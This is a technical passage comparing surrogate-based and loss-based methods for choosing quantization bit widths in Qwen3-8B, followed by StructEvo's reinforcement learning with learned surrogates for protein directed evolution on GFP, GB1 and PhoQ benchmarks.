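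Optimizing a surrogate with a simple formula may not require a policy or a long search. HIGGS, a quantization method, assumes that the total increase in loss is the sum of the increases from quantizing each weight matrix. Suppose reducing matrix A from 4 bits to 2 raises the loss by 0.4, and doing the same to matrix B raises it by 0.2. If only one can stay at 4 bits, keeping A at 4 bits gives the lower predicted loss. For hundreds of matrices, dynamic programming finds the best combination by adding one matrix at a time and keeping the best plan for each amount of storage used so far.

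Helcig and Alistarh (2026), in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, compared this approach with methods that use the language model's actual loss. Each method had to choose bits for 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B. IMPQ, another surrogate method, adds interactions between pairs of matrices but allows only two bit widths. EvoPress is an evolutionary search. Helcig and Alistarh's own method, RCO, gives each possible bit width a probability and adjusts the probabilities along the gradient of the loss, correcting them after every step so that the expected size stays on budget. The original model's perplexity on this test set was 10.96:

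| Average bits | HIGGS | IMPQ | EvoPress | RCO, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 32.07 | 24.18 | 21.40 | 20.47 |
| 2.5 | 20.08 | 18.79 | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| 3.5 | 11.65 | 12.31 | 11.50 | 11.41 |
| 4.0 | 11.28 | 11.42 | 11.16 | 11.14 |
| Time | about 2 hours | about 2 hours | 11 to 14 hours | 1 to 3.6 hours |

The perplexity from HIGGS is 57 percent higher than RCO's at 2.25 bits, but only 2 percent higher at 3.5 bits and 1 percent higher at 4 bits. Adding up the separate effects of compressing each matrix works well while the damage is small. Under heavy compression, errors in different matrices affect each other, so the additive formula is wrong and solving it exactly still gives a poor result.

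The surrogates did not save time either. RCO's fastest setting took 62 minutes, about half as long as HIGGS, and stayed within 2.3 percent of the best RCO result at every size. But RCO needs the gradient of the loss, which an LLM judge that returns only a score does not provide. Computing the gradient requires access to the language model's weights and enough memory.

### When every evaluation is a laboratory test

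Protein design is a better case for surrogates because using fewer tokens can shorten a language-model evaluation but not a laboratory test. *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (Nie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a PPO policy to improve proteins by changing one amino acid at a time. Its system, StructEvo, uses the refitting loop described earlier and sends the most promising new proteins to the true evaluator in each round.

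The hardest test was to make green fluorescent protein brighter, starting from 2,426 dim variants. The best 128 of these averaged 0.09 on a scale where 1 matches the brightest variant in the full dataset. After 15 rounds of 128 true evaluations each, the best 128 new variants averaged 1.00.

The policy trained for 15,000 steps and needed a score at each one to decide whether the protein had improved. The surrogate used 4,346 true evaluations, including the starting data, so it replaced at least three times as many evaluations as it used. It is unclear from the description whether the 15,000 steps were repeated in every round. If they were, the ratio would be about 52. The number of true evaluations is also slightly uncertain, because Nie and colleagues mention 3,840 proposed proteins in one analysis, twice as many as 15 rounds of 128 would give.

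The surrogate only partly explains the result. The next-best method averaged 0.86 with the same number of rounds and evaluations, and several of the competitors also used learned predictors. When Nie and colleagues kept the surrogate but had the policy choose the position and the new amino acid in a single step, the average fell to 0.75. The true evaluator in this test was also a neural network, used in place of a laboratory, so the experiment measures how many laboratory tests a surrogate could save but did not include any.

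Two smaller tests used laboratory results. Each allowed changes at only four positions, which gives 160,000 combinations, nearly all of which researchers had already measured. For the protein GB1, StructEvo looked up 480 results (0.3 percent of the total), and its best variant scored 0.99 on average, where 1 is the best in the dataset. CLADE 2.0, which uses a surrogate to score every combination instead of training a policy, reached 0.94. The two methods use different surrogates, so the difference may not come from reinforcement learning. For PhoQ, where almost two-thirds of the variants score zero, StructEvo's best variant averaged only 0.64, also with 480 results.
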